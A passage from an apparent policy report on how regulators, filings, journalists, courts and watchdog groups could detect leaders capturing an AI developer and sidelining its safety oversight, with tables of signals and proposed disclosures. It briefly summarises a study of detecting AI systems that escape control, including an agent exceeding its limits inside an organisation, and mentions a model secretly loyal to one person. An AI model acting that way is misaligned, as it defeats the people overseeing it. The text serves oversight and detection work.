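A developer may not have to file anything when its head of safety leaves. According to the Reynolds Center for Business Journalism, the SEC's rule on reporting departures officially covers directors, principal officers and the executives whose pay the company has to publish, though some companies report other departures too. SEC staff guidance reproduced by PwC says that a company that takes away a covered officer's duties has to report it as a termination, even if she keeps her title and her job. A developer could promise to treat its head of safety the same way, so that a quiet demotion would become public within days.

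Companies also don't have to report discussions about whether a director should resign. If OpenAI had been a listed company in October 2023, Sam Altman's reported effort to remove Helen Toner would not have required a filing. Nor does a company have to file if it decides not to nominate a director for another term. Observers would have to notice that the director was missing from the next list of candidates and ask why.

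Subsidiaries are another gap. The SEC (2017) accepts that a listed company has to report changes only among its own directors and principal officers. Demis Hassabis could therefore leave Google DeepMind without Alphabet filing an 8-K, unless Alphabet counted him among its own top officers. The same applies to whoever runs xAI inside SpaceX.

Anthropic's unusual structure creates other gaps. Its trustees aren't directors, so the rule on directors' exits doesn't cover them. The founders matter even if they hold no senior post, because they share control of the 50.1 percent vote. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' special share disappears. Observers would have about 18 months' notice of that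 change if they knew how many founders were left.

Nasdaq requires listed companies to disclose ethics-code waivers they grant to executives. Ethics codes mostly deal with conflicts of interest and honest accounts, but a developer could add a rule that no executive may use its most capable models without logging. It would then probably have to disclose any exemption for its chief executive. The disclosure requirement would not catch someone who ignored the code instead of asking for a waiver.

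Anyone who buys a share of Anthropic gets a stockholder's inspection right, but using it requires some credible evidence of wrongdoing, not just curiosity about the safety committee.

### Reporters, courts and watchdog groups

Journalists have no right to documents, but they are often the first outsiders to learn that something is wrong. Their stories tend to come after a dispute has begun, because that is when insiders start to talk. Reporters also depend on access to executives for other stories, which can discourage them from exposing wrongdoing. The incentives are better for a large scandal. Dyck and colleagues found that journalists who exposed a fraud were more likely than comparable reporters to move to a better job.

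Courts are slower but see far more. Mira Murati's 2022 memo to Altman became public in a 2026 trial, long after it could have served as a warning. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a newer case, in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. If the case reaches the exchange of documents, it could reveal who overruled whom. But parties often settle before then, and a judge can seal sensitive papers.

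Watchdog groups mostly work from public material:

- The Future of Life Institute last updated its AI Safety Index in July 2026.
- The Midas Project logs changes to developers' published safety policies.
- Not For Private Gain follows OpenAI's restructuring.
- AIWI advises insiders who are thinking of reporting a concern.

These groups don't depend on developers for money as paid auditors do, though their donors may influence them. They can also face legal demands. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project and several other nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, saying it wanted to know about their connections to Elon Musk. A small group may need a lawyer before it can safely publish anything serious.

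#### How far public data goes

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined what investigators can learn from open sources about AI systems that escape human control. They interviewed 14 specialists and rated 12 kinds of evidence. The paper is about AI behaviour, not executives who take control of a company. Its "institutional compromise" scenario involves an AI agent that exceeds its limits inside an organisation.

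Some of the paper's ratings still carry over. The researchers rate procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as easy to monitor but only of medium value. They place a high value on signs that a system is making unexpected outside connections. An outsider has little chance of detecting these signs, but a regulator with access could find them easily, so the right to see internal data can matter more than investigative skill. Many of the most revealing records belong to the companies, and the researchers conclude that open sources can only complement them. They acknowledge that nobody has tested their methods against a confirmed loss of control.

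The best use of public data in detecting capture is probably to justify a request for private data. If comparing an old copy of a web page with the current one shows that a safety committee has lost its veto over releases, that doesn't prove a takeover, but it gives an attorney general or a director a specific question to ask. The paper recommends permanent monitoring with funding from outside the industry. Continuity matters even more for detecting capture, because someone must have saved the old page.

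### Match each signal to a watcher

In the table below, "soon" means within days or weeks, "late" means usually after the outcome, and "can ask" means that at least one regulator has grounds to request the information from some developers. Safety staff are insiders, but the table includes them because the other watchers depend on them. The ratings are judgements.

| Signal | Safety staff | Regulators | Stock market filings | Press and courts | Watchdog groups |
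|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors don't hear about bad results | Rarely | Can ask | No | Late | No |
| An oversight team's requests for compute fail | Soon | Can ask | No | Late | No |
| The charter or bylaws change | Soon | In advance at OpenAI | Soon | Soon | Soon |
| A safety policy changes | Soon | Soon | No | Soon | Soon |
| The head of safety leaves or loses independence | Soon | Can ask | Only if she is a top officer | Soon | Soon |
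| An independent director resigns | Soon | Soon | Soon | Soon | Soon |
| Outside testers lose access | Soon | Can ask | No | Late | When testers publish |
| An executive gets a secret exemption | Sometimes | Can ask | Only for some waivers | Late | No |
| Somebody presses an overseer to resign | Rarely | No | No | Late | No |
| Leadership openly defies a check | Soon | Soon | Sometimes | Soon | Soon |

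Filings and watchdog groups are most useful for detecting changes to public documents. Even an observer with no legal rights can find these changes, including ones like xAI's that go unnoticed in a state registry.

The hard part is the signals that nobody outside can routinely see. A specific disclosure would help with most of them:

| Hidden signal | Disclosure that would reveal it | Who could require it |
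|---|---|---|
| Directors don't hear about bad results | The dates on which the safety committee received each model's final test results and each serious incident report | An attorney general, by agreement; state lawmakers |
| Requests for compute fail | Compute requested and received, and time spent waiting, for oversight teams and all other teams | The EU AI Office |
| An executive gets a secret exemption | The number of accounts exempt from logging, the executives among them and who approved each one | Lawmakers, as part of the published framework |
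| Somebody presses an overseer to resign | A statement from every departing director or trustee, including directors whom the company doesn't nominate again | The SEC for directors; the trust agreement for trustees |
| A model is secretly loyal to one person | No published figure would be enough; outside auditors would need the training data and code | Lawmakers, or an agreement with the developer |

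The first disclosure is the least sensitive, because a date reveals nothing about how a model works. The date is also hard to fake for long, since the staff who sent the results know when they sent them. Compute figures are more sensitive, so a developer could give them to a regulator in confidence and publish only the comparison between teams.

A leader who has captured a company can also publish false numbers. Disclosures are more reliable if lying in them is an offence and if somebody other than the chief executive has to sign them. The company should have to release departing directors from any confidentiality agreement that covers their reasons for leaving, because a statement drafted by its lawyers may hide those reasons.

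Until such rules exist, where an outsider should take evidence depends on the developer. Evidence about OpenAI should go to California's attorney general, who can raise it at the next quarterly meeting. Anthropic's trustees can replace most of its board, so evidence about Anthropic should go to them first, and also to the SEC if the company has misled investors. Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable trustees, which leaves the EU AI Office and, if a company has broken its published framework, California's attorney general.
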